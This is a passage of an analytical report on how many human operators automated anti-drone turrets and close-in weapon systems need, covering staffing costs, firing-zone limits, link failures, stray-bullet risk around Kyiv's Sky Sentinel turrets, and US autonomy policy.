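*Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* (Cummings and Mekdeci, 2013) examines whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. In this example, it does only if the team divides the targets immediately. If the team takes three seconds to agree who has which target, each person has nine seconds left, enough for one decision, and the team handles four targets instead of eight. Software could assign the targets faster, but it would have to show everyone who was responsible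 for each target, so that two people did not review the same drone while another went unreviewed.

Several sites can also share operators if their turrets can be controlled remotely, as Kyiv's reportedly are from tens of kilometres away. Suppose five cities each need four people for their worst raid. Separate crews would require 20 people on watch. If the enemy never attacks more than two cities at once, a shared team of eight would be enough. The saving disappears if the enemy attacks all five together, and a failed data link could leave a city with nobody to approve its turrets' shots.

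It is simpler to hand over part of the sky to a second operator. When radar shows a raid approaching from the north, the second operator can take over the north-eastern sector while the first keeps the north-western one. Each then has fewer targets and can learn the friendly traffic in a smaller area. The second operator needs time to learn what the first already knows, such as which helicopter is returning late, so the handover has to happen before the 12 seconds begin.

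A fast target may also enter another sector while an operator is still reviewing it. A jet drone flying at 165 metres a second, for example, covers almost two kilometres in 12 seconds. One workable rule is that whoever starts reviewing a target keeps it until they have decided, even if it leaves their sector. This avoids starting a second review too late, but the operator must be able to control the mounts on both sides of the boundary.

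## How many people existing systems use

Armed forces publish the range and rate of fire of their automatic guns much more readily than the number of people who supervise them. Several of the best-known weapons have no reliable public figure for the ratio of operators to weapons. The fullest recent descriptions come from Ukraine, where journalists have visited the rooms from which civilians run machine-gun turrets, but even their accounts don't give the number of turrets per operator.

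### Guns on ships

The best evidence about who staffs a Phalanx panel is still the 1987 inquiry into the *Stark*. The ship's only Phalanx operator also ran a radar console. NavWeaps lists one person at a monitoring station for later versions, but it is unclear from this figure whether that person has other work, or whether a destroyer with two mounts has one such person or two. On an aircraft carrier with four mounts, each person could be monitoring anywhere from one to four mounts.

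A warship keeps a full watch in its combat information centre day and night, whatever weapons it carries. If someone on that watch also operates the Phalanx panel, the ship needs nobody extra, whereas a dedicated operator has to be taken from other work. But when one sailor covers two posts, both lose their operator if he leaves the room, as happened on the *Stark*.

Dutch warships usually carry one or two Goalkeepers. The upgrade that lets several work together should make it easier for one person to supervise a pair. Whether the Dutch navy staffs them that way is not public.

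### The land-based Phalanx

The U.S. Army had received 22 land-based Phalanxes by 2008. They have defended bases in Iraq and Afghanistan and, in 2026, in the war with Iran.

Accounts differ somewhat on what their operators do. Scharre describes approval mode, while Singer says operators have half a second to override the gun, which sounds like veto mode. Both could be right if different bases used different settings or if the Army changed its practice.

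Neither writer gives the number of guns per operator, and no reliable public figure exists for any of the three wars. One person could plausibly approve shots for several guns, because the computer already keeps fire away from friendly aircraft. The size of a battery is a poor guide to the ratio, because most of a battery's soldiers load, repair, guard or move the equipment.

### Border guns in Israel and South Korea

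Two well-known automatic guns on land borders are a useful comparison to close-in weapons because they also aim themselves and have a remote operator. They are not close-in weapons themselves, because they fire at people instead of missiles or drones.

Israel deployed Sentry Tech along the Gaza fence in 2007. Pillboxes a few hundred metres apart each hold a heavy machine gun under a protective cover, and fibre-optic cables connect them to an operator's station. The gun can find a target and stay aimed at it, but a person has to fire. According to published descriptions, one soldier operates the weapon, which could mean one soldier for each pillbox or one for a whole row.

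Sentry Tech's operators have shot dozens of people with the system. According to Israeli sources, authorising a lethal shot is complicated but can take less than two minutes. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second needs nearly 17 minutes to cross the 1,500 metres that each gun covers, so a soldier could make several such decisions before the person reached the fence. A jet drone flying at 165 metres a second would cover almost 20 kilometres in two minutes. Sentry Tech's operators therefore have far more time than operators defending against such a drone, but their judgement is harder because the figure on the screen may be a farmer.

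Samsung built the SGR-A1 gun to replace human sentries in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. Accounts have long differed on whether it can fire without a person's permission, and there is no reliable public figure for how many guns one soldier oversees.

The Super aEgis II is a later South Korean gun. Its maker, DoDAAM, says that it can fire automatically but that every customer has set it to require human confirmation. If so, a weapon's abilities are a poor guide to its staffing, because these buyers kept an operator they could have done without at the moment of firing.

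### Turrets near the front in Ukraine

More than ten Ukrainian military units use a compact anti-drone turret, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. The K-2 Brigade was the first to use it in combat. The turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the shot by pressing one button. It is particularly useful against drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, because jamming doesn't affect them.

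The ministry describes one operator and one turret but doesn't say whether the same soldier may run a second. Sharing an operator between turrets probably helps less near the front, because somebody has to be close enough to each turret to reload it and move it when the enemy finds its position, and that person can usually operate it too.

Russian accounts describe a similar division of work. The Russian news site Lenta.ru relays a claim by the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika that a gun module with AI aiming needs one operator, while an ordinary mobile gun team needs three or four people to work the searchlight, fire the gun, coordinate and drive. With the AI module, the operator only checks the data and permits fire. The channel names no unit that has reduced its crew this way, so its figure is better treated as a forecast than a record of actual staffing.

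### Carmine Sky's turrets over Kyiv

Carmine Sky is a Ukrainian company that has sold air defence to businesses since January 2026. A government resolution of November 2025 allows companies to protect their own staff, factories and power facilities against drones. By mid-October 2026, almost 100 companies had joined the scheme and formed about 50 groups, according to LB.ua's *Приватна ППО знищила понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (2026). Only six companies' groups were on combat duty, while the rest were still training or forming. Nova Poshta, a parcel delivery firm, is one of the participants.

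According to Inshe.tv, the company told visiting BBC journalists in early November that it had 17 Sky Sentinel turrets in Kyiv. The turret described in the report stands on a concrete block about three metres high that looks like a guard's cabin but holds only communications and power equipment. The operators work in a command post deep underground.

Most of the operators are civilians. Focus' *Турели для противодействия дронам РФ* lists couriers, police officers, taxi drivers and some former soldiers among the staff. Operators in a basement in the Kharkiv region had a few weeks' training before they started, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina pregătește civili pentru lupta anti-dronă*, which relays a BBC report. A company representative told Reuters that recruits take a lie-detector test and repeat it every three months (The Straits Times, *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine*). This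 vetting may keep out spies, but it has little to do with whether an operator would notice a wrong target.

A few weeks is probably enough to learn the controls, but it is very short for learning when to doubt the computer, which Hawley thought took Patriot crews years. Carmine Sky's operators depend on the air force for that knowledge, because the air force can see the whole sky, while they see a camera picture of a small part.

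Neither the company nor the air force has published the number of turrets per operator. Inshe.tv reports that the operators at the command post run "dozens" of turrets between them, and that journalists saw several people at work in one of its rooms. These figures don't give a reliable ratio, because there may have been more operators in other rooms. "Dozens" is also more than the 17 turrets in Kyiv, so it presumably includes turrets elsewhere; Carmine Sky also works in the Kharkiv region.

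The ratio also depends on how much the operators steer the guns. The BBC report says the turret aims itself, but later describes operators using game joysticks to point the gun at a target on the screen. The Straits Times describes them searching for targets with gamepads. If an operator has to steer, one person can fight with only one turret at a time, however many are on the monitors. If the joystick is mainly for looking around and choosing a target, the operator can move to the next turret as soon as the first has permission to fire.

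### Who fires the Kyiv turrets

Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, and Carmine Sky describe the last step differently. Ihnat said the turrets can detect targets and open fire "without direct operator intervention", according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. The developers had made the same claim earlier, Kyiv Post reported. *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a U.S. Army paper that recommends buying similar weapons, also describes a system that engages drones autonomously.

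Carmine Sky says an operator confirms each shot. A Deutsche Welle report on the company, relayed by UNIAN, calls the turrets semi-autonomous for this reason. In October, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, described similar turrets as machine guns under the control of artificial intelligence. His explanation of the Carmine Sky project on television was closer to the company's account. Odessa Journal's *Private air defense unit integrated into Ukraine’s national air defense network* quotes him as saying that the AI "helps the operator detect targets and engage them".

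UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* falls between the two accounts. It says the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims, which could describe a person with a veto or one who approves the shot but does not help aim it.

The accounts could both be true if they concerned different turrets, but this looks unlikely. RBC-Ukraine's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel* reports that Ihnat confirmed the Kyiv turrets were Sky Sentinels, the model that Carmine Sky operates. Donors had paid for 22 of them, and five went to an army battalion in the Sumy region. That leaves 17, the same number the company says it has in Kyiv. The match may be a coincidence, because the official counts are inconsistent. UNITED24 (2026), the government's fundraising platform, counted more than 12 in Kyiv and planned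 eight more for the surrounding region. Together with the five in Sumy, that is more than the 22 that donors had paid for.

More likely, Ihnat and the developers were describing what the turret can do, while the company was describing how it uses the turret. "Without direct operator intervention" might also mean only that nobody aims by hand. Carmine Sky's account is better evidence of daily practice because the company employs the operators and has let reporters watch them holding the controls. Its account doesn't rule out a setting in which the turrets fire by themselves during a large raid.

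The company also distinguishes pressing the button from deciding to fire. Its representative told Reuters that "targets and the decision to open fire is made solely by them", meaning the air force. By this account, each shot involves at least two people, an air force controller who permits it and a civilian who carries it out.

A jet drone is within a turret's reach for only about 12 seconds, so the controller probably gives permission for a whole group of drones while it is still 20 or 30 kilometres away. If so, the civilian's press is mainly a last check that the camera shows a drone, and one controller may be responsible for many turrets. The number of turrets per controller isn't public either.

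| System | Mode | People on watch | Mounts per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on the *Stark*, 1987 | Left in stand-by | One, with a second duty | 1 | U.S. Navy inquiry |
| Phalanx on a carrier | Manual or automatic | Not public at the panel | Not public; 3 or 4 per tactical action officer | NavWeaps for the number of mounts |
| Goalkeeper | Automatic once activated | Not public | Not public | None |
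| Land-based Phalanx | Approval or veto; accounts differ | Not public | Not public | Scharre; Singer |
| Sentry Tech | Approval | One soldier | Unclear | Published descriptions |
| SGR-A1 | Disputed | Not public | Not public | None |
| Ukrainian front-line turret | Approval | One operator | Probably 1 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Sky Sentinel in Kyiv | Approval, according to the company | Several in one room; total not public | Not public | Inshe.tv |
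| Russian AI gun module | Approval | One, as a claim | 1 | Lenta.ru |

### What the makers and the ministry claim for the turrets

Published results don't establish how many operators the turrets need. Carmine Sky, which sells the turret service, puts the turrets' effectiveness at 85 per cent, according to Unmanned Airspace's *C-UAS-as-a-service*, but the published reports don't define the figure. It could be the share of drones within range that were shot down, or the share of drones fired at that were shot down, which would leave out any drone the operator was too slow to approve firing at. The company's communications specialist also said that anything entering the turret's range "won't fly any further", which would mean 100 per cent effectiveness.

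The defence ministry says automated turrets in the private air defence scheme have destroyed more than 60 aerial targets. UA.News' *A private military company destroyed more than 60 aerial targets* credits one company in its title, but the ministry's statement covers private air defence as a whole. The ministry helped to develop the turrets and wants more companies to join, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. It doesn't say how many drones got past the turrets.

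If 60 were 85 per cent of the drones engaged, the turrets would have missed about 11. Nobody has published the number of misses, and the two claims may not cover the same turrets or months.

Sixty targets between January and late October is about one every five days across the whole scheme, so an operator may sit through many watches without firing. But the ministry says dozens of those targets came over Kyiv in the last month alone, and a fan-out calculation based on quiet nights would leave the company short of people during a raid.

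A log of the shots that operators refused would be better evidence about staffing than either claim. Navies could keep such a log for the Phalanx, for example.

### The cost of a watch seat

A seat on watch is a position that someone must fill around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40, one seat takes 4.2 people. The number of turrets each operator handles therefore has a large effect on staffing. Seventeen turrets with an operator each need about 71 people. With one operator for every four turrets, they need 21 people to fill five seats, because four seats would cover only 16 turrets.

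These figures are minimums. If each person works 44 weeks a year and spends the rest on holiday, sick leave or courses, each seat needs about five people, which raises the totals for the two arrangements to 84 and 25. The developers estimate that one city would need 10 to 30 turrets. With one operator per turret and the simple multiplier of 4.2 people per seat, that would require 42 to 126 people.

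The number of people needed to staff one seat around the clock depends heavily on who is working. A sailor at sea who stands watch eight hours a day covers 56 hours a week, so three sailors can fill a seat. Volunteers usually work fewer hours. The Washington Post's *Drones swarm Kyiv every night* describes civilians with ordinary jobs who work several 12-hour shifts a week on crewed guns. If each worked two shifts, a seat would need seven volunteers. The Straits Times reports that private air defence groups also let recruits fit their duty around other work, so these groups may have many staff even when few are on watch.

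Staffing the seats only at night would halve the number of operators needed, but Russia could then attack by day. A company might keep one or two people on watch in daylight and call in the others when radar detects distant drones. A jet drone detected 30 kilometres away would arrive in about three minutes, which is enough time for someone asleep in the next room to reach a seat, but not for someone at home.

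Donors have paid for many of the turrets, but operators also have to be paid every month. If each operator costs $10,000 a year (an invented figure), one seat costs $42,000 a year, and its total wages exceed the $150,000 price of a turret after about three and a half years. Sharing the seat among four turrets reduces the cost to $10,500 a year per turret.

In the Kyiv example, sharing operators reduces the number of people needed by about 50, but how much it weakens the defence depends on the raid. If each operator can make two decisions while a jet drone is in range, five operators can review ten drones, provided that software divides the targets well. Seventeen operators could review 34, but that many approvals would be useless unless the turrets could also shoot at 34 drones in 12 seconds. Most raids would come within range of only some turrets, because each turret reaches only two kilometres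 and they are spread across the city. Five operators may therefore be enough for a moderate raid, but not for one in which drones arrive at many turrets at once.

### Where automation saves the most people

The table compares the savings at each step for 17 guns, using the Russian claim that one operator replaces three or four people and the same 40-hour week. It assumes that a crewed gun needs its full team at all hours, though real mobile teams don't always maintain that level of staffing.

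| Arrangement for 17 guns | People on watch at once | People needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Crew of four on each gun | 68 | 286 |
| Crew of three on each gun | 51 | 214 |
| One operator for each turret | 17 | 71 |
| One operator for every four turrets | 5 | 21 |
| Nobody on watch | 0 | 0 |

Replacing crews of four with one operator each saves about 214 people. Sharing each operator among up to four turrets saves another 50, and removing the last five operator seats saves 21 more. Even if the Russian channel exaggerates and a crewed gun needs only three people, the first step saves about 143. Most of the saving comes from machines that find the drone and aim the gun, and a force can get that saving while a person approves every shot. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic aiming than for automatic firing.

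The comparison slightly overstates how much the turrets reduce the number of people needed, because some of the crew's work remains. A gun on a lorry still needs a driver. A fixed turret doesn't, but it can't follow the drones when they change their route, so covering the same area may take more guns.

Every turret also needs someone to bring ammunition, replace worn barrels and check the alignment. The developers told UNITED24 Media that one millimetre of play in a moving part can put shots tens of metres off at a distance. An operator many kilometres away may discover a loose part or a dirty lens only when the turret misses, whereas a crew beside the gun would notice it.

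Suppose, as a made-up example of how maintenance changes the totals, that each of the 17 turrets needs two visits a week and a pair of technicians can make 20 visits a week. The company then needs two pairs, or four people. Keeping another pair on call around the clock takes 8.4 more people. Adding these 12 or so technicians brings the total to about 84 people with one operator per turret and 33 with one for every four turrets, so sharing operators still cuts the staff by more than half. With nobody on watch, a city would still have to pay about 12 technicians to keep the guns working.

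The need for technicians also limits what remote control can do. If a turret jams during a raid, its operator can only switch to another one, and the repair team may not be able to reach the gun safely until the drones have gone.

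## How firing zones and firing rules limit the weapon

People set limits in advance on where, when and at what a turret with no operator may fire. Some limits are much harder to change than others. Recutting a metal cam on a ship's gun takes engineers, while an officer can change a firing rule over the radio. A city could do without operators and keep only technicians if such limits prevented every wrong shot, but each limit also stops the gun from firing at some genuine targets. An attacker who learns of a limit can exploit that gap.

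The table starts with the limits that are hardest to change. Makers rarely publish what their weapons do when the power or the data link fails, so the last column gives the likely effect.

| Limit | Error it prevents | Attack it lets through | Who can change it | If power or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and cut-outs | Hitting one's own ship | One from behind the ship's structure | Engineers | Stop stays; an electrically fired gun can't fire without power |
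| Permitted directions and elevations | Firing towards neighbours or homes | One through the forbidden arc | Officer in charge of the weapon | Last setting stays |
| Range gate | Firing at distant traffic | A missile launched from further out | Officer in charge of the weapon | Last setting stays |
| Speed, course and size filters | Firing at birds and passing aircraft | A target unlike the expected ones | Operator, within the designer's bounds | Last setting stays |
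| Friend-or-foe signals | Firing at friends that reply | An enemy with a copied reply | Headquarters that issues the codes | A friend looks unknown |
| Air corridors | Firing at planned flights | A drone inside the corridor | Airspace controllers | Corridor goes out of date |
| "Hold", "tight" and "free" | Firing at unidentified aircraft | A target identified too late | Air defence commander | Crew follows the last order |
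| Armed hours and alerts | Firing during ordinary traffic | An attack before the alarm | Local commander | Mount may stay off, or stay armed |

### Keeping a gun off its own ship

Naval guns have two mechanical safeguards. A limit stop cuts the power to the mount's drive before the gun can turn into a forbidden direction. A firing cut-out lets the gun turn freely but prevents it from firing while it points at its own ship. *Firing Equipment (General)*, a naval training text, explains that in a cut-out, a shaped disc called a cam turns with the gun, and a follower resting on the cam shifts as the barrel rises or falls. When the follower reaches a raised part of the cam, it breaks the firing circuit.

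The cam's shape has to match the ship, and according to *System Alignment*, from a US Navy gunnery manual, the calculations are so complicated that a naval weapons centre does them by computer and makes the cams for each ship. Crews then check the cams before every firing. According to the manual, whenever a ship's guns have caused casualties by hitting the ship's own superstructure, the cause was negligence. Either the cams were badly cut or aligned, or the cut-outs had stopped working because nobody had maintained them.

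Parts of the ship that open or move also affect where a gun can safely fire. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older textbook, tells crews to plot the safe zone of a 20-millimetre gun with its ammunition lockers open, since they may be open in battle. A zone plotted with the lockers shut could allow the gun to hit an open lid.

The two safeguards protect against different faults. At Lohatla, a part in the gun's turning gear broke, so a device that only cut the motor's power might not have kept the barrels from turning. A firing cut-out could still have stopped the shots if the gun fired electrically and the cut-out could sense where the barrels were pointing.

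The Phalanx turns 150 degrees to either side of its centre line, which leaves a 60-degree wedge where it cannot point. If the *Stark*'s mount faced the stern, that wedge covered 30 degrees on each side of the bow, and the missiles came in at its edge.

Forbidden arcs can also exist only in software, which makes them easier to change. In *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation for the gun's manufacturer, Raytheon, Martin (2007) lists "programmable and dynamic no-engage sectors" among the features a site defence needs. A dynamic sector could follow a helicopter as it moves. Martin also recommends at least two guns per site for all-round cover, placed so that both can engage. A second gun can cover the arc where the first may not fire, but it adds another mount for someone to oversee.

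### Range, speed, course and size

A range gate sets the nearest and farthest distances at which the weapon accepts a target. It does not affect how far the shells fly. A Phalanx hit the *Missouri* when the ship was well beyond the gun's effective range.

A speed filter is an easy way to ignore birds. A turret that ignores everything slower than 150 kilometres an hour rules out nearly all birds but can still engage a propeller drone flying at 200. In a headwind of 60 kilometres an hour, however, that drone covers the ground at only 140, and the turret ignores it. A drone that slows down to hit a bridge, as one did in Kyiv, could also drop below the limit. Lowering the limit to 100 would solve both problems, but more light aircraft and a few fast birds would then pass the filter.

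An upper limit on target speed can go out of date. A limit of 300 kilometres an hour, set when Russia's attack drones all had propellers, would have excluded every jet drone that came later. Sky Sentinel's developers say it can hit targets flying at up to 800 kilometres an hour, according to RBC-Ukraine. That range includes the jet drones, but also most helicopters and many aeroplanes.

Filtering by course works particularly well against rockets and mortar shells because they can't turn. Martin says the land-based Phalanx predicts where a round will land and engages those that can reach the defended area. This saves ammunition, and the gun fires fewer shells over neighbouring areas. However, a rocket heading for a town beside the base may get through even if the gun could have hit it.

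Filtering targets by size is less useful now that attack drones vary so much. Sky Sentinel's developers say that in field trials it hit targets a fifth the size of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed propeller drone. A filter loose enough to accept such small targets would probably accept Ukraine's own interceptor drones too.

### Friendly aircraft and closed skies

A correct reply to an identification signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, as the loss of the British Tornado showed. The naval Phalanx doesn't use such signals, and Martin shows an identification radar only as an option at land-based sites.

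An air corridor is a route and a band of heights that controllers reserve for friendly traffic, and the guns may not fire into it. It doesn't depend on equipment in the aircraft. It protects aircraft that keep to the plan, but not a damaged one taking the shortest way home. An enemy who watches the traffic for long enough can also send a drone down the same route.

Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilians, which makes every other limit work better, but its fighters and helicopters still fly. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy also wants to defend Kyiv with both turrets and interceptor drones, according to RBC-Ukraine.

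Interceptor drones are hard to exclude with filters. An interceptor has to fly faster than a Shahed to catch it from behind, so a minimum speed will not separate them. Filtering by course helps while the interceptor is flying out to meet the attack, because it is moving away from the turret. Once it turns to chase the Shahed, both are heading for the same bridge. The turret then needs either a data link that reports the interceptor's position or a person who knows where it is.

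### "Hold", "tight" and "free"

Air defence commanders commonly use three standing orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or when someone gives a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. ("Weapons hold" is a general rule for a force, while the hold-fire command stops a particular mount.)

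The weapon may fire at a contact that nobody can identify under "free" but not under "tight". Holding fire under "tight" protects a friend with a broken radio, but it also lets an unidentified missile through.

An automatic gun may be unable to implement these orders by itself. A Phalanx in automatic mode is in effect always "free" to fire at anything that meets its threat criteria. A captain under "tight" orders therefore has to either switch the gun to manual so that a sailor can identify targets, or treat anything that flies like a missile as identified. The second choice is reasonable far out at sea, but much less so near an air base.

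Limiting a weapon to certain hours or alerts is simpler. A turret that works only during air-raid alarms can't hit a police helicopter at other times, and the alarm warns people nearby before the turret fires. But a drone may arrive before the alarm, or nobody may arm the weapon, as happened on the *Hanit*.

### When the link or the power fails

An operator may be tens of kilometres from the turret, and an attacker may cut or jam the link between them. In approval mode, the turret then stops firing because no approval can reach it. In veto mode, it keeps firing and the operator can no longer stop it, so it is effectively in preset mode. A maker can prevent this by having the turret hold fire when the link drops, but then an enemy can stop it from firing by attacking the link.

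Soldiers can control the land-based Phalanx in Martin's presentation from several kilometres away through a fibre-optic cable. If the cable breaks, soldiers can take over at an operator station on the weapon's trailer. Sky Sentinel's base has no room for an operator, and there is no public account of what the turret does if it loses contact with the command post. Sending someone to it during a raid would be slow and dangerous.

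Losing incoming information is harder to notice than losing control. If the link that reports friendly aircraft stops, the turret may keep the last forbidden sector it received. A helicopter flying at 60 metres a second travels 3.6 kilometres in a minute and leaves that sector within that time. A sensible design would make permission to fire expire after a short time unless someone renewed it, and would keep a ban in force until someone lifted it. After a failure, the turret would then fail to engage some targets, but it would not keep firing on old permission.

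A power cut can also make the computer restart with the factory firing limits instead of the current ones. The zone on the commander's map then no longer matches the one the gun uses, so someone has to check the limits after every restart.

### Where the shells and bullets land

Over open sea, nearly all of a naval Phalanx's solid tungsten shot falls harmlessly into the water. Martin says the same ammunition "could be lethal" on land, where the gun instead fires explosive shells that self-destruct.

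His claim that the explosive shell "eliminates" harm to people nearby is too strong. The shell still breaks into fragments, and some shells may fail to explode. If one in a hundred failed (an invented figure), a burst of 100 would on average drop one live shell on the base or the town, which is still far better than dropping 100 solid ones.

The Kyiv turrets fire ordinary .50-calibre (12.7 mm) machine-gun bullets. A bullet that misses can fly six to seven kilometres, more than three times the turret's stated effective range. Inshe.tv reports that Oleksandr, the Carmine Sky representative who showed the turrets to the BBC, called hits beyond two kilometres "holy random".

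A rough calculation from the bullet's weight and shape suggests that it falls at about 70 metres a second if it tumbles and up to 150 metres a second if it stays stable. At the lower speed it carries about 100 joules, more than the 80 joules that weapons analysts have often treated as enough to kill. Bullets fired at a low angle are more dangerous. One fired at five degrees above the horizontal comes down three or four kilometres away, probably still travelling at over 200 metres a second, and can enter a building through a window.

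Any one bullet is unlikely to hit someone. Suppose a district has 3,000 people per square kilometre, one in ten is outdoors, and each person covers a fifth of a square metre seen from above. The people outdoors then cover 0.006 per cent of the ground. A three-second burst fires about 40 bullets, so if they all miss their target and fall steeply, they would hit about one person per 400 bursts. If only one person in 100 is outdoors, they would hit about one person per 4,000 bursts.

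According to Inshe.tv, the Kyiv operator, Carmine Sky, also put a laser called Blysk on duty in early November 2026, and the company considers its lasers safer for people nearby than the turrets. Blysk reaches about one kilometre and needs several seconds to burn through a Shahed's body. A jet drone covers that distance in six seconds. The laser hit nothing in its first few days, which were cloudy and foggy.

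### Turrets over Kyiv

Ukraine hurried the turrets into Kyiv in early October 2026, after Russian strikes on the city's Southern Bridge. Several stand on bridges, which are good places for them because drones attacking a bridge have to come to it, and the river below has fewer people than the streets. On 5 October, Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser on military technology, told residents to keep away from windows during alarms because bullets that miss their target fall to the ground, the Ukrainian news site ForUA reported.

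Other advice was to follow the "two walls" rule, which means sheltering inside a building with two walls between oneself and the street. Komentari, another Ukrainian news site, gave falling debris and ricocheting bullets as the reasons.

Many residents were alarmed, though most of the published reactions come from Russian newspapers, which had good reason to choose the angriest. Moskovsky Komsomolets quoted one person who wrote that the turret would shoot right through a flat, and another who asked whether AI could now decide to fire at houses. The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted a resident who hoped the AI would not go into "Terminator mode". The newspaper also said that a neural network would decide when to fire, which contradicts the company's statement that an operator confirms each shot.

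The fear of bullets going through flats is reasonable, even if a hostile paper reported it, because a .50-calibre bullet can go through many ordinary walls at close range. The risk depends on whether the turret could ever fire that low, and no one has published its permitted arcs. RBC-Ukraine gives it a 360-degree field of fire, but that is how far the mount can turn, and its operators may allow less.

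Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, the air force reserve officer, said in The New Voice of Ukraine that the turrets "fire strictly into the air at moving aerial targets", and that people should avoid windows during any air raid because wreckage falls and a drone's warhead may explode at window height. His reply answers the fear that a turret will aim at a flat but doesn't deal with the bullets that Beskrestnov had warned about the day before. Khrapchynskyi also said the turrets create clouds of shrapnel, which ordinary bullets don't do.

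Oleksandr, from the company, warned the visiting journalists that "a ballistic bullet does not choose its target." When an alarm sounded during the visit, everyone nearby, including the journalists and soldiers, ran for cover because the turret was due to fire within seconds.

Another danger is that Russia may attack the air defences themselves, so placing them among homes puts the residents at risk. Yurii Knutov, a Russian military commentator, made this point in Moskovsky Komsomolets while arguing Russia's case, but the point is sound. It applies less to a turret on a bridge that Russia is already trying to hit.

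### The arc of one bridge turret

An invented example shows how much of the sky a safe arc would rule out. A turret stands in the middle of a bridge over a straight river one kilometre wide, with its gun 25 metres above ground level. Blocks of flats 50 metres high line both banks.

The gun has to point almost three degrees above the horizontal to clear the roofs 500 metres away. The officer in charge adds two degrees for scatter and vibration, setting a minimum elevation of five degrees. This should prevent bullets from hitting the nearest flats directly, but many that miss their target will still land elsewhere in the city.

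The minimum elevation also delays fire against low-flying drones. A drone flying in at 50 metres above the gun's height enters the permitted zone only when it is about 570 metres away. From there, a propeller drone arrives in ten seconds and a jet drone in three and a half. Without the limit, the turret could have fired at the jet drone from two kilometres away, 12 seconds before it arrived.

If the officer wants every miss to land in the river and a bullet can fly 6.5 kilometres, the gun may point no more than 4.4 degrees to either side of the river's centre line. Upstream and downstream together, the gun can cover less than 18 degrees of the horizon, or about a twentieth of it. A drone arriving over either bank could reach the bridge without entering the firing zone.

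A second turret one kilometre upstream would not help much under the same rule. It would have a side view of the drone, but it could fire only when the drone was within about 77 metres of the centre line. A jet drone covers that distance in half a second and then hits the bridge.

A city that uses ordinary bullets therefore has to accept that some will fall where people live. The warnings about windows are in effect part of the firing zone, because the officer can't stop bullets from landing in the streets and the city has to try to keep people away. Self-destructing shells would be better, but the Phalanx shell was made for a 20-millimetre cannon, which is far larger than the M2 Browning machine gun on these turrets.

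The officer can still ban fire in the most dangerous directions. Banning it across a 60-degree sector that contains a hospital would protect the patients from most direct fire, but an attacker who learned of the ban could send every drone through that sector. Changing the banned sector from night to night would make the ban harder to exploit, but on some nights the weapon could then fire toward the hospital.

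### Whether a zone can replace a supervisor

People who favour control before the attack are right in some places. On a warship far from friendly traffic, a supervisor who checked each target would add little. Kyiv's closed airspace gives the turrets there some of the same advantage.

Settings that were correct when the officer entered them can become wrong when something new enters the zone, because the gun still follows them exactly. The new arrival may be a friendly fighter chasing a drone, a kind of drone that the speed filter excludes, or a repair crew on the bridge, far from the target but close to the muzzle. The *Yūgiri*'s gun hit a known friendly aircraft even in a planned exercise.

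Someone must therefore keep the zone up to date with very recent positions. A fighter flying at 250 metres a second may have moved 7.5 kilometres if its last reported position is 30 seconds old. Since a turret reaches two kilometres, every turret within 9.5 kilometres of the old position has to hold fire to be sure of not hitting the fighter. That circle covers about 280 square kilometres, a third of Kyiv. If the position is only two seconds old, the circle shrinks to about 20 square kilometres. The fighter is probably chasing a drone, so the turrets holding fire may be the ones needed to shoot it down.

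An automatic link can update positions that fast, but a person has to notice when an aircraft is missing from it, as the *Gettysburg*'s watch failed to do. A person also has to open and close corridors and update the turrets on changes that no radar detects. If each change takes two minutes to enter and check, six changes an hour take up a fifth of that person's time. Twenty an hour take up two-thirds, close to the 70 per cent at which operators' performance usually begins to suffer.

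Keeping the zone up to date is a watch duty, even if the person doing it never looks through a turret's camera. The work grows with the amount of friendly traffic but hardly at all with the number of guns, provided that a network sends each change to all of them. One person could keep the zone for 17 turrets as easily as for four, but one wrong entry would also reach all 17. The same person should have a hold-fire switch for the whole group, because they will usually be the first to hear that a friendly aircraft has strayed into the zone.

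## What law and military policy require

No published rule sets a ratio of operators to close-in weapons or requires a dedicated operator for each mount. Armed forces may set such numbers in their internal watch orders, but they rarely release those. The public rules cover whether someone can stop the weapon, what it may fire at, how thoroughly its makers tested it and who has to consider the people nearby. These rules limit how many weapons one operator can cover, but commanders have to work out the number themselves.

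### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites the government's explanation that no single level of judgment suits every situation. People can exercise judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A captain who studies the traffic before setting the Phalanx to automatic may therefore have exercised enough judgment for the whole watch.

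Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This resembles veto mode, but the definition depends on the weapon's design, not on whether anyone is on watch, so a Phalanx in automatic with nobody at the panel still meets it while working in preset mode.

The directive does not define "unacceptable". If one mistaken burst at an airliner is unacceptable, hardly any fast gun meets the definition, because the burst is over before an operator can react. The definition makes more sense if it means that an operator must be able to stop a faulty weapon before it fires on more targets. Paul Scharre describes the supervisor's job in much the same way. He led the group that drafted the 2012 version, according to the introduction to his commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

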